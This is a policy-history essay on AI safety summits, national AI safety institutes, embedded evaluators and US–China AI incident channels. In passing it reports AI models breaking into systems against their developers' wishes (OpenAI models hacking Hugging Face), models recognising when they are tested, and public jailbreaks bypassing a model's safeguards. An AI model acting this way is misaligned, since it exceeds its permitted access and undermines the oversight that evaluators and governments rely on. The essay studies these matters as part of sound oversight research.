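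If the AI summits stopped after Geneva, they would leave much less law behind than Obama's nuclear security summits did. The Seoul commitments are the most likely to last, because legislators have used the same idea. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models built on them, according to Velasco and colleagues, and in 2025 California passed a law requiring the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. The summits have also helped start the scientific report and several national institutes, which have their own staff and budgets. But governments have not agreed on a contact group for AI, or on which existing body would take over the subject. The governments at the nuclear summits could hand much of their work to the IAEA, which was already nearly sixty years old.

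## 2023 to 2026: national AI safety institutes

The governments at Bletchley planned to test frontier models, but in early 2023 few of them employed anyone who could. Britain and the United States each responded by creating an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, and several other governments followed. British ministers cited the taskforce that had bought the country's Covid-19 vaccines, and the Americans relied on the reputation of their national standards agency. Neither country modeled its institute on the IAEA.

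### From the Vaccine Taskforce to the AI Safety Institute

The UK's £100 million AI taskforce began in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, and AI companies agreed to work with it the following month. Foundation models are general-purpose systems such as those behind ChatGPT. In the government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, ministers called the taskforce "modelled on the success of the COVID-19 Vaccines Taskforce".

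The British government set up the Vaccine Taskforce in April 2020 under Kate Bingham, a biotechnology investor who reported to the prime minister. Her team ordered several vaccines before anyone knew which would work, and helped manufacturers with trials and production. Britain therefore had doses ready when its regulator approved the first vaccine that December.

The AI taskforce started with a similar purpose. Ministers wanted Britain to have "sovereign" capabilities in foundation models and to use them widely. They planned to spend the money on infrastructure and on buying AI for public services, and expected the first pilots within six months. They presented safety mainly as a way to win the trust of businesses and the public.

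In June they appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair. Like Bingham, he reported directly to the prime minister, and he agreed to sell his holdings in companies that build foundation models. The taskforce would have "the same agility and delegated authority" as its predecessor, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. By then its main job for the coming months was safety research ahead of the summit.

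Hogarth hired quickly. When he arrived, the science department had about 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, who had three years' experience. Eleven weeks later the team had more than 50 years of combined experience, according to the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), which took that name in the same report. By the end of October the team had 150 years, Hogarth (2023) reported.

There is less evidence that the taskforce had delegated authority. Hogarth called it "a start-up inside government", but its spending went through the same Treasury controls as the rest of the department's, and the department's top official answered for the money. The September report does not mention the Vaccine Taskforce, but it alludes to the Manhattan Project when Hogarth credits his director, Ollie Ilott, with the energy of General Groves, who ran that project.

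Ilott led the Cabinet Office's Covid strategy team in the first year of the pandemic, so he may have brought some habits from that period to the AI taskforce. The two taskforces also share a department. Jones (2025), a director general at the science department that houses the AI institute, gave the official account when the Covid-19 inquiry asked about the Vaccine Taskforce's structure and processes.

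In November 2023 the government made the taskforce permanent as the AI Safety Institute. The institute took over the research and testing, while the department kept the work of finding new uses for AI in the public sector and building national capability, according to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). The parts that most resembled the Vaccine Taskforce therefore never reached the institute, and its founding paper does not name the Vaccine Taskforce as a precedent. The paper only notes that cybersecurity, nuclear power and food safety have processes similar to some possible ways of sharing information.

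The Vaccine Taskforce shaped how ministers set up the UK institute, with an investor in charge, a direct line to the prime minister and fast recruitment, but not what the institute does. Kate Bingham, who led the taskforce, could offer manufacturers large orders, whereas the institute depends on AI companies for access to their models and has little to offer in return except expertise.

### The American institute inside NIST

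The United States announced its institute at the Bletchley summit and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST, founded in 1901, maintains the country's units of measurement and develops technical standards that companies mostly adopt by choice. In January 2023 it had published a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI.

*Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2023) quotes Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo as saying the institute would build on "NIST's long history of developing standards". In her prepared text for Bletchley, *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), she also recalled that the superpowers of the nuclear age had created "global mechanisms of assurance". But the laboratory and consortium she was announcing had no authority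 to inspect.

NIST's standing helped the institute recruit partners, because companies were used to working with the agency and did not have to fear fines from it. NIST (2023) gave interested organisations a month to apply to join the consortium, which had about 280 members a year later, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements to let the institute test their major new models before and after release.

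Placing the institute in NIST also limited it. Congress allowed it up to $10 million for 2024, a small fraction of what Britain had given its taskforce. NIST was used to asking industry to help write standards, which suited the consortium but did not prepare NIST to tell a company that its product was too dangerous. Because the Commerce Department had set up the institute without a law establishing it, a new administration could change its purpose without asking Congress.

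The OECD's policy database describes the British institute as the model for those in the United States, Japan, Canada, France, South Korea and Singapore, but this is only partly convincing for the United States. The Americans took the name that Sunak had announced six days earlier, but they chose a different kind of host, NIST, and justified the choice by its record.

A better explanation for the similarity of the two institutes is that both drew on a small group of researchers who had already been testing models. ARC Evals, a non-profit, was one of the British taskforce's partners in September 2023. It had examined some of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before their release to see whether they could copy themselves and adapt to obstacles. Paul Christiano, who co-founded its parent organisation, sat on the taskforce's advisory board and became head of AI safety at the American institute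 in April 2024. This is carrying in the strict sense, although the practice was only months old and no minister named it as a precedent.

### What an institute does with a model

In June 2023 the leading companies promised the British taskforce early or priority access to their models. Neither that promise nor the later American agreements were legally required, so a company could break its promise and withhold a model without breaking the law.

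The company then gives the testers access, usually online and to a nearly finished version, so that the model's files stay with the company. It may also supply a version without the usual safeguards so that testers can see what the underlying system can do. Britain's AI Safety Institute says it had begun testing models before release by February 2024.

The British founding paper lists four areas to test. Evaluators look for abilities in a model that would help criminals or terrorists, such as skill in hacking or biology, and for effects on society, such as bias and manipulation. They test its safeguards by attacking them. They also look for abilities that could lead to loss of control, such as deceiving the people in charge of it or copying itself. For many of these tests, staff give the model a task and the tools to carry it out, then compare its success with that of earlier models or people.

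The institute gives its findings to the company, which can strengthen its safeguards, and to others in government. It may publish a summary later. Britain promised to share results "as appropriate", which lets the institute and the companies decide what to share. Tests for weapons risks draw on secret knowledge, so only governments can do some of this work, and the public will never see all the results.

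The first joint test that the two institutes published covered an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic released the model on 22 October 2024, and the institutes published their report on 19 November. The model succeeded 36 per cent of the time on apprentice-level hacking tasks, compared with 29 per cent for the best model the British institute had previously tested. Later models have scored far higher. The testers also found that publicly known methods of bypassing the model's safeguards worked in most cases. The institutes did not say in the report whether Anthropic should have released the model.

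The institutes have good reason to avoid declaring models safe. Suppose a model gives dangerous help in one of every 1,000 conversations of some kind. An evaluator who runs 300 of these conversations has a 74 per cent chance of seeing no failure, yet a million such conversations would produce about 1,000 failures. Evaluators are more likely to find failures if they deliberately try to provoke them, but they cannot try everything. The British government therefore said that its institute would never designate a system as "safe".

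### Three older kinds of body

When Sunak announced the institute, he said governments should test models because companies should not be "marking their own homework". He also argued that governments could not write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand. A measurement laboratory fits that reasoning better than a regulator does. Other, older bodies that examine products and companies have more power.

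| Body | Access | Standard of judgment | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement laboratory, such as NIST | Customers bring instruments to it | Agreed units | Reports the error |
| Product regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Makers must submit evidence before they sell a new drug | Safety and effectiveness, as defined in law | Refuses approval |
| Inspectorate, such as Britain's Health and Safety Executive | Inspectors may enter workplaces | Legal duties of employers | Orders work to stop, or prosecutes |
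| AI safety institute | Companies agree to give it | Comparison with earlier models and with people | Tells the company and the government |

The institutes most closely resemble measurement laboratories, but they have no standard units. National laboratories check that a kilogram is the same in London and Washington by measuring the same objects in turn. But two teams testing the same AI model can get very different scores because one phrased the task differently or gave the model better tools. Partly for this reason, the British institute made the "science of evaluations" one of its research subjects. It was particularly concerned that testers might underestimate what a model could do.

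A drug's maker has to show that it is safe before selling it, so the regulator does not have to find the danger itself. The FDA acquired the power to require this in stages. A 1938 law made companies submit evidence of safety, but they could sell the drug if the agency did not object in time. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly asking for more data. In 1962, after the drug had caused thousands of birth defects elsewhere, Congress required companies to get the FDA's approval before selling a drug. An AI safety institute might develop in the same way, but the FDA had a legal power to object from the beginning.

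Health and safety inspectors in Britain can enter a workplace at any reasonable time, take samples and question staff. They don't need a court order to stop an activity that risks serious injury. Such powers would matter for AI because much of the danger arises inside AI companies, before there is a product to submit for review.

The British and American institutes started without the power to demand a model, enter a company's premises, delay a release, order a model's withdrawal or fine a company that misled them. They also could not require a company to say what it had done about their findings. The main exception among such bodies is the European Union's AI Office, which is part of the European Commission and enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Under the act, the Commission can demand information, evaluate models itself, require developers to restrict or withdraw them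 and impose fines. Enforcement begins in August 2026.

### Other countries and the network

Japan opened an AI safety institute in February 2024 in an agency that promotes information technology. The institute had about 30 staff in 2025. Singapore gave the role of safety institute to a university centre that it had founded with S$50 million in 2022. South Korea placed its institute in a state electronics laboratory in November 2024 and planned for about 30 staff. Canada opened an institute in the same month with C$50 million over five years, and Australia announced one a year later with A$29.9 million.

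France asked four existing bodies to work together instead of creating a new one. They included its cybersecurity agency and its national measurement laboratory, which is the closest parallel to the American choice of NIST. India linked universities and other institutions through a central hub. Chinese institutions formed an association in early 2025 to represent the country in discussions with foreign institutes.

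The British institute remained the best funded of those that have published a budget. In 2025 it had £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. In 2023 ministers had promised to maintain the taskforce's funding for the rest of the decade, if the institute could show that it still needed the money.

Around the time of the Seoul summit, ten governments agreed to connect their institutes, and in November 2024 they launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. The members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Kenya had no institute, and China was not a member. The members ran joint tests, in which several teams examined the same model and compared their methods, much as measurement laboratories do with a standard weight.

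Those laboratories are supported by a permanent international bureau near Paris. Seventeen states created it by signing the Metre Convention in 1875, and it still coordinates the world's units of measurement. The AI network has no treaty or bureau and relies on its members' own staff. The United States, its first chair, changed its own policy within months.

### Why "safety" disappeared from the names

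In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute's founding paper of 2023 had already put both safety and security in its scope and listed cybercrime and weapons among the first things to test. This contradicts the OECD's description of the change as a broader mandate that added cyber threats and hostile uses of AI. The clearer change was that the institute would not focus on bias, which had been on the 2023 list, or on freedom of speech, according to Peter Kyle, the technology secretary.

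The United States followed in June 2025, when the Commerce Department turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, who had succeeded Raimondo, complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The center kept the voluntary agreements and the tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks. Its new tasks were to examine foreign AI systems and resist foreign rules that burden American companies. In September 2025, it published an unfavourable assessment of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

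In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name is clumsy but describes the members' work more accurately. It also let the United States stay in the group after its government had dropped the term "AI safety institute". Japan, South Korea and Canada kept "safety" in the names of their institutes.

The Trump administration had come to associate "safety" with regulation, while "security" and "standards" had support across parties. The main technical work continued after the name changes, so the names mostly reflect which politicians an institute needed to satisfy. The exception is research on bias and other harms to society, which declined as "safety" was dropped from the names.

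### Early access and the power to block a model

The American government gained much more control over AI companies in 2026, by other means. In June an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the government would see the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that the government did not intend to license them. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that this is licensing in practice.

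Companies now have a strong reason to cooperate with an early test, even if the framework calls it voluntary, because the Commerce Department, which houses the renamed institute, can block a model. The department already had that power under trade law. Blocking a model looks something like a drug regulator's refusal, but without the same procedure. A drug company knows what evidence the FDA wants, receives reasons for a refusal and can appeal. In early November the administration was still declining to release information about its framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

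On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. The accord provides for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards, and leaves room for future laws. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. The same day, Trump ordered the government to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage. If officials apply the order literally, it would rename the American center a second time.

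### Bank examiners

The accord's outside evaluators have a precedent in bank supervision, which people hardly mentioned in 2023. Those who looked to finance for a model that year usually meant the Financial Stability Board or the Financial Action Task Force, neither of which examines individual banks. In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that every frontier company give a team of evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. He wrote that this "has precedent in the banking industry", where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) criticised his essay within days.

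Embedding evaluators inside AI companies is a response to a weakness in the institutes' method. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught recent incidents that arose much earlier in development, such as one involving Hugging Face. A company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, and much of the risk depends on the company's own monitoring and procedures. Models may also recognise that they are being tested. An evaluator inside the company can examine all of this, as a bank examiner can look at the loans as well as the published accounts. Apollo is seeking such work, so it has an interest in the argument, but the problem it describes is real.

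Anthropic began with METR, the non-profit formerly called ARC Evals. Under the arrangement described in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR publishes the results of its risk assessments. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with access similar to that of the company's own risk teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can remove information in agreed categories, and it decides what falls into them.

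METR's first major report under these terms appeared on 5 November and assessed how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and state where they depended on missing evidence, according to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

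For an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from a report that Anthropic had written. They reported that Anthropic had the right to block the review entirely but removed nothing. Evaluators with deeper access see more of what a company wants to keep secret, so their reports can be harder for outsiders to check.

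American bank examiners' reports are also confidential, so secrecy alone does not invalidate the comparison with banks. But Amodei's evaluators can only investigate and report, while bank examiners can make a bank stop a line of business, limit its growth or change its managers, and in extreme cases can close it, Julie Andersen Hill, a specialist in banking law and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, told CNBC. Hill argued that if a company picks the evaluators, controls what they see and can ignore their conclusions, they resemble an internal compliance department, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese summary of the CNBC report.

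Gyges adds that METR is too small and too close to the industry. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with such ties to a client might have to withdraw from the audit. Governments face the same shortage of independent experts, and Britain dealt with it in 2023 by making Hogarth sell his holdings. But civil servants work for the state, while METR relies on Anthropic to grant it access.

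Examiners with full powers can fail as well. Before Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, its supervisors had recorded 31 unresolved problems, and the Federal Reserve later concluded that they had not pressed the bank hard enough to fix them. Hill also noted that supervisors have often grown too close to the banks, and that constant supervision costs large firms less, relative to their size, than small ones. These criticisms of the banking model are no reason to expect evaluators without its powers to do better.

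Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including the evaluators' funding, access and independence. American banks pay fees for their supervision but cannot choose or dismiss their examiners.

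## The United States, China and Cold War confidence-building, 2024 to 2026

The international network of AI institutes did not include China, whose companies are the main rivals to the American frontier developers. The American and Chinese governments have instead discussed AI directly. Commentators often compare these talks with the confidence-building measures of the Cold War, such as the hotline and advance notice of missile tests. Such measures lower the risk of war by accident or misunderstanding without limiting anyone's weapons.

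### What the Cold War measures were for

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. The Americans needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. He broadcast his final reply on the radio because it was quicker. The following June the two governments agreed to set up a direct line, which opened on 30 August 1963. It used teleprinters rather than telephones, which gave each side a written text and time to think. Each side wrote in its own language, and operators tested the line every hour.

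Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, during the Six-Day War of June 1967. President Johnson used the line to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, why American carrier aircraft were flying towards the area.

Leaders could choose what to send on the hotline, if anything, but the accidents agreement of September 1971 required them to report certain events. American bombers had crashed with nuclear weapons on board in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968, and there was a risk that one side would mistake such an accident for an attack. Each government promised to tell the other at once about any accidental or unexplained event that might set off a nuclear weapon and risk a war. It also had to report unidentified objects that appeared on its missile warning systems and announce missile tests that would extend beyond its territory towards the other country.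 If one of its weapons was involved in an accident, it had to try to make that weapon harmless.

American and Soviet ships and aircraft followed and harassed each other, and in May 1967 an American destroyer, the *Walker*, collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 banned simulated attacks, such as aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships, and required vessels on surveillance duty to keep clear. Officers from the two navies met privately every year to review recent incidents. They kept meeting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and again after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983.

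In the early 1980s Senator John Warner, who had signed the naval agreement as Secretary of the Navy, and Senator Sam Nunn worried that a terrorist's nuclear bomb could start a war between the superpowers. They proposed crisis centres that Americans and Soviets would staff together. The more modest agreement of September 1987 on Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers gave each capital its own centre, with staff on duty day and night to exchange standard notices, at first mainly about missile launches. Leaders kept the hotline for emergencies.

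Scientists from both sides of the Cold War had their own unofficial channel. In 1957 twenty-two of them met in the Canadian village of Pugwash to discuss nuclear weapons, and the Pugwash conferences have continued ever since. At these and related meetings in the 1960s, American scientists argued that missile defences would only push the other side to build more missiles. Soviet premier Kosygin rejected that argument when American leaders put it to him in 1967, but in 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting such defences. Cost and Soviet fear of the American programme also influenced that decision, so nobody can say how much the scientists contributed.

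### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Biden and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. A month earlier, Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, and Graham Allison, a historian of the Cuban missile crisis, had urged them in Foreign Affairs to do so, drawing on the history of nuclear arms control. American officials were already preparing for the summit, so the article may have made little difference.

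The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation, and Yang Tao, who headed the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America, led the Chinese one. Each side explained how it assessed and managed the risks of AI. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their AI industry. China wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI.

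The delegations issued no joint text. American officials had said beforehand that they did not expect one and would not bargain over export controls. The Biden administration left office without holding a second round of talks.

The one agreed sentence came from Biden and Xi's meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, where they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments published it. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, and American officials had been pressing China and Russia to match it.

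A Soviet false alarm in 1983 helps explain why governments care about this. On 26 September that year, a new satellite system reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm and reported it as one. The satellites had misread sunlight on clouds. A machine with authority to pass the warning on, or to act on it, might have treated the satellite data as correct.

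The sentence agreed in Lima, however, covers only the final decision. A president can make that decision and still depend on software that selects the intelligence, ranks the threats and recommends a response. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) treats this gradual integration of AI into military decision-making as a danger even if neither country hands over control of its weapons. In a 2021 paper on military AI, which Lonergan quotes, China warned of a similar risk, "the deepening of strategic miscalculation".

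### The summits of 2026

Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. An essay by Fudan University's centre for AI governance (Fudan University, 2026) credited the visit with moving AI into "a more pragmatic framework for bilateral strategic dialogue". On 20 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York for economic talks, where Bessent proposed the notices of AI incidents. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), the Chinese account of the talks, has a single sentence on AI, at the end.

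China's commerce ministry called the New York meeting the first dialogue on AI between the two countries, Roytburg reported. Their diplomats had met on the subject in Geneva two years earlier, so the ministry may have meant the first in the new format. The talks had passed from security officials and diplomats to tariff negotiators.

Xi was in the United States from 23 to 25 September, while Altman and Amodei were addressing the UN Security Council. On the 24th Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position. A few hours later Xi told him that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "under human control". Trump had misdescribed China's position, but the governments still reached an agreement.

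The Chinese text, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), covers AI in three sentences. Under it, the two countries would set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, hold its next exchange in November, and establish "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The American text, quoted beside it in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is almost identical but uses "SI", for "super intelligence", instead of "AI". According to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), the White House said China had agreed to use Trump's term too, but the Chinese text doesn't use it.

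The armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The memorandum is separate from the AI channel, and the published texts do not explain how the two would work together if an AI incident involved the military.

China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026). It also had other forums, including the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it had launched in July. On 10 November Bessent gave more detail on American aims, saying he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

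### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they had agreed it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Bessent described a firmer understanding on CNBC, saying the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

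Those two promises differ. If humans must take part in every military decision, the rule would cover a ship's gun that fires automatically at an incoming missile. If the rule applies only to major actions, it probably allows that gun, and perhaps a swarm of small drones that choose their own targets. Bessent did not say what counts as "major". The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which can permit weapons that pick targets without a person approving each one. Taken literally, Bessent's broader promise would be stricter.

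The Chinese account did not include either version. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the countries should coordinate against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The article mentions neither military decisions nor the incident channel. Both governments published the narrow Lima sentence of 2024, whereas the much broader Shenzhen understanding rests on an American official's television interview. China has not publicly contradicted him, but other countries would find it hard to hold China to his words.

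Nine days after the meeting, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Neither government has published a joint text from Shenzhen or operating rules for the channel. Their accounts of the summit do not mention a separate session of the AI dialogue, so the leaders' conversation may have been the November exchange they had promised.

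The presidents expect to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Reuters expects the decisions left for that meeting to concern tariffs and the trade truce.

### Who made the Cold War comparison

Journalists and analysts often compared the proposed line to a Cold War hotline. Before the September summit, the American news site Axios likened it to the "red phone" of the Cuban missile crisis, according to Gazete Oksijen's *Axios yazdı* (2026), a Turkish report. A ChinaTechNews headline called it "Nuclear-Hotline-Style." Al Bayan's column *الذكاء الاصطناعي.. الخط الساخن قبل القواعد* (2026) opens with the crisis of 1962 and argues for setting up the hotline before the rules, as its Arabic title puts it.

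The officials used other comparisons. Bessent justified the notification proposal by saying that greater transparency mattered "just like with any cross-border activity". The September texts mention no Cold War agreement. Their closest reference is the phrase "strategic stability", a Cold War term for a nuclear balance in which neither side gains by striking first. The two governments now apply the phrase to their whole relationship, including trade, so it is weak evidence that they had the older agreements in mind.

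The nuclear sentence from Lima has a better documented connection to Cold War confidence-building. In June 2023 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, proposed to the Arms Control Association that the five recognised nuclear powers give notice of missile launches, set up crisis lines among themselves and keep a human "in the loop" in nuclear command. The first two proposals updated the 1963 and 1971 measures. Seventeen months later Biden secured Xi's agreement to the Lima sentence on human control. The American side, at least, carried over an approach from nuclear diplomacy.

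The scientists have been more open about their Cold War model. In March 2024 Chinese and Western AI researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, a leading computer scientist at Tsinghua University, met in Beijing. In a joint statement they recalled how scientists and governments had cooperated to avert nuclear catastrophe in the Cold War, and set out red lines that no AI system should cross, such as copying itself without permission. Like the Pugwash scientists, they met without their governments' authority. But much of the knowledge they would need to exchange belongs to companies, which have commercial reasons to withhold it.

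### The new channel beside the older ones

Lonergan suggests judging the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures. She argues that they are not arms control, because they do not restrain either country or provide for verification or enforcement. Even by the more lenient standard for confidence-building measures, the channel is unfinished, because the governments have not published the details that the Cold War agreements settled.

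| | Hotline, 1963 | Risk Reduction Centers, 1987 | AI channel, agreed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a message | A leader's decision to write | Events on an agreed list, such as a missile launch | "AI incidents", with no public definition |
| Who answers | Operators on duty, who pass the text to the leader | Duty officers in the State Department and the Soviet defence ministry, at any hour | No public information |
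| Form of the message | Free text in the sender's language | Standard forms | No public information |
| What happens next | The other leader decides whether and how to reply | Officers confirm receipt and inform the relevant officials | No public information |

The trigger is the hardest of these to settle. A missile launch is a physical event that radar or a satellite can confirm. An AI incident could be a model helping someone make a weapon, criminals using AI in a cyberattack, or a model breaking into a computer system against its developer's wishes. The last of these happened in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face.

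If an American model did the same to a power company in Shanghai, Washington would, under the logic of the 1971 agreement, quickly tell Beijing that the intrusion was an accident and that the developer was shutting the model down. But in 1971 the armed forces owned the weapons and knew when they had lost one. Here a private company would have to notice the intrusion, recognise it as serious and tell the government before the government could tell China. Beijing would also have little reason to believe the message, because a state that had broken in deliberately would say the same thing. To explain the accident properly, the Americans might have to reveal what the model can do.

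In 2013 Obama and Putin agreed to use the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers for messages about cyber incidents as well. In October 2016 the Obama administration used this channel to warn Russia against interfering in the presidential election, and Russia's reply was noncommittal. The channel delivered the message to the right people at once, as designed, but it could not settle who was responsible or make the other side stop.

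The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* describes experts' proposals for a hotline devoted to incidents involving autonomous AI, together with rules that would keep AI out of nuclear systems and require human control over consequential cyberattacks. Limiting the hotline to such incidents would make it easier to define when to use it. If an incident leaves only minutes to respond, duty officers would also need authority to reply before their superiors had met.

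### When China did not pick up

Past experience gives reason to doubt they would have that authority. The United States and China agreed on a presidential hotline in 1998. In May 1999 American aircraft in a NATO operation bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, killing three people. President Clinton tried to call Jiang Zemin to apologise, but Jiang did not take the call until a week after the bombing.

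In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the island. For hours American diplomats and officers could not get senior Chinese officials on the phone. China held the crew for eleven days.

The two defence ministries set up their own telephone link in 2008, which also proved unreliable when relations were bad. China cancelled several military dialogues in August 2022 after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China refused, saying the Americans had not created the right atmosphere for a call. Regular contacts resumed after Biden and Xi met that November.

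The reasons for these silences are political rather than technical. Senior Chinese officers may not be free to speak until the political leadership has settled its position, which can take days. Refusing a call is a way to show displeasure. American officials say China also objects that crisis lines, like seat belts for a reckless driver, make it safer for the United States to operate close to China's coast.

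That objection is weaker for AI in one respect, because a model could cause trouble without either country approaching the other's coast, and the model at fault could be Chinese. But the habit of withholding contact would do more damage than it did in 1999 or 2001, because a spreading computer attack cannot be held in place, as a ship or aircraft can, while leaders decide what to say.

The United States and China have had a hotline for computer crime before. They agreed on it in 2015 as part of a deal against the theft of trade secrets, which also included regular meetings between ministers. The meetings stopped within a few years as relations worsened, and the Trump administration accused China of breaking the deal in 2018. The new AI channel also depends on the relationship between the two leaders. Bessent called their four meetings in a year "historic in their frequency", according to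 Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), but frequent summits may not outlast these two presidents.

### Whether talking helps

Supporters think this is why the talks need regular work at lower levels. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), by three specialists from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American research organisation, argues for "a habit of talking" before an emergency arises. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, told the Associated Press that he sees the September agreements as an attempt to make stability "more durable and institutionalized" (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026).

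The Cold War gives them some support. The hotline came eight years before the accidents agreement, which relied on it for urgent messages. The Risk Reduction Centers later carried the notices that arms control treaties required. Each measure made the next one easier to set up, and the people involved learned whom to call and what a normal message looked like.

The opposing argument is that talks without verification let both sides look responsible while they keep racing. The Soviet Union, for example, had about 4,000 nuclear warheads when the hotline opened and about 40,000 in 1986. The hotline did not cause that growth, and its designers never expected it to limit weapons, but the precedent gives little reason to expect an incident channel to slow the development of AI.

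Events in November 2026 support the sceptics. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese users rent in data centres abroad. On the day of the meeting, Trump said that he would not allow strong regulation of AI. The next day, Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but value AI for competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

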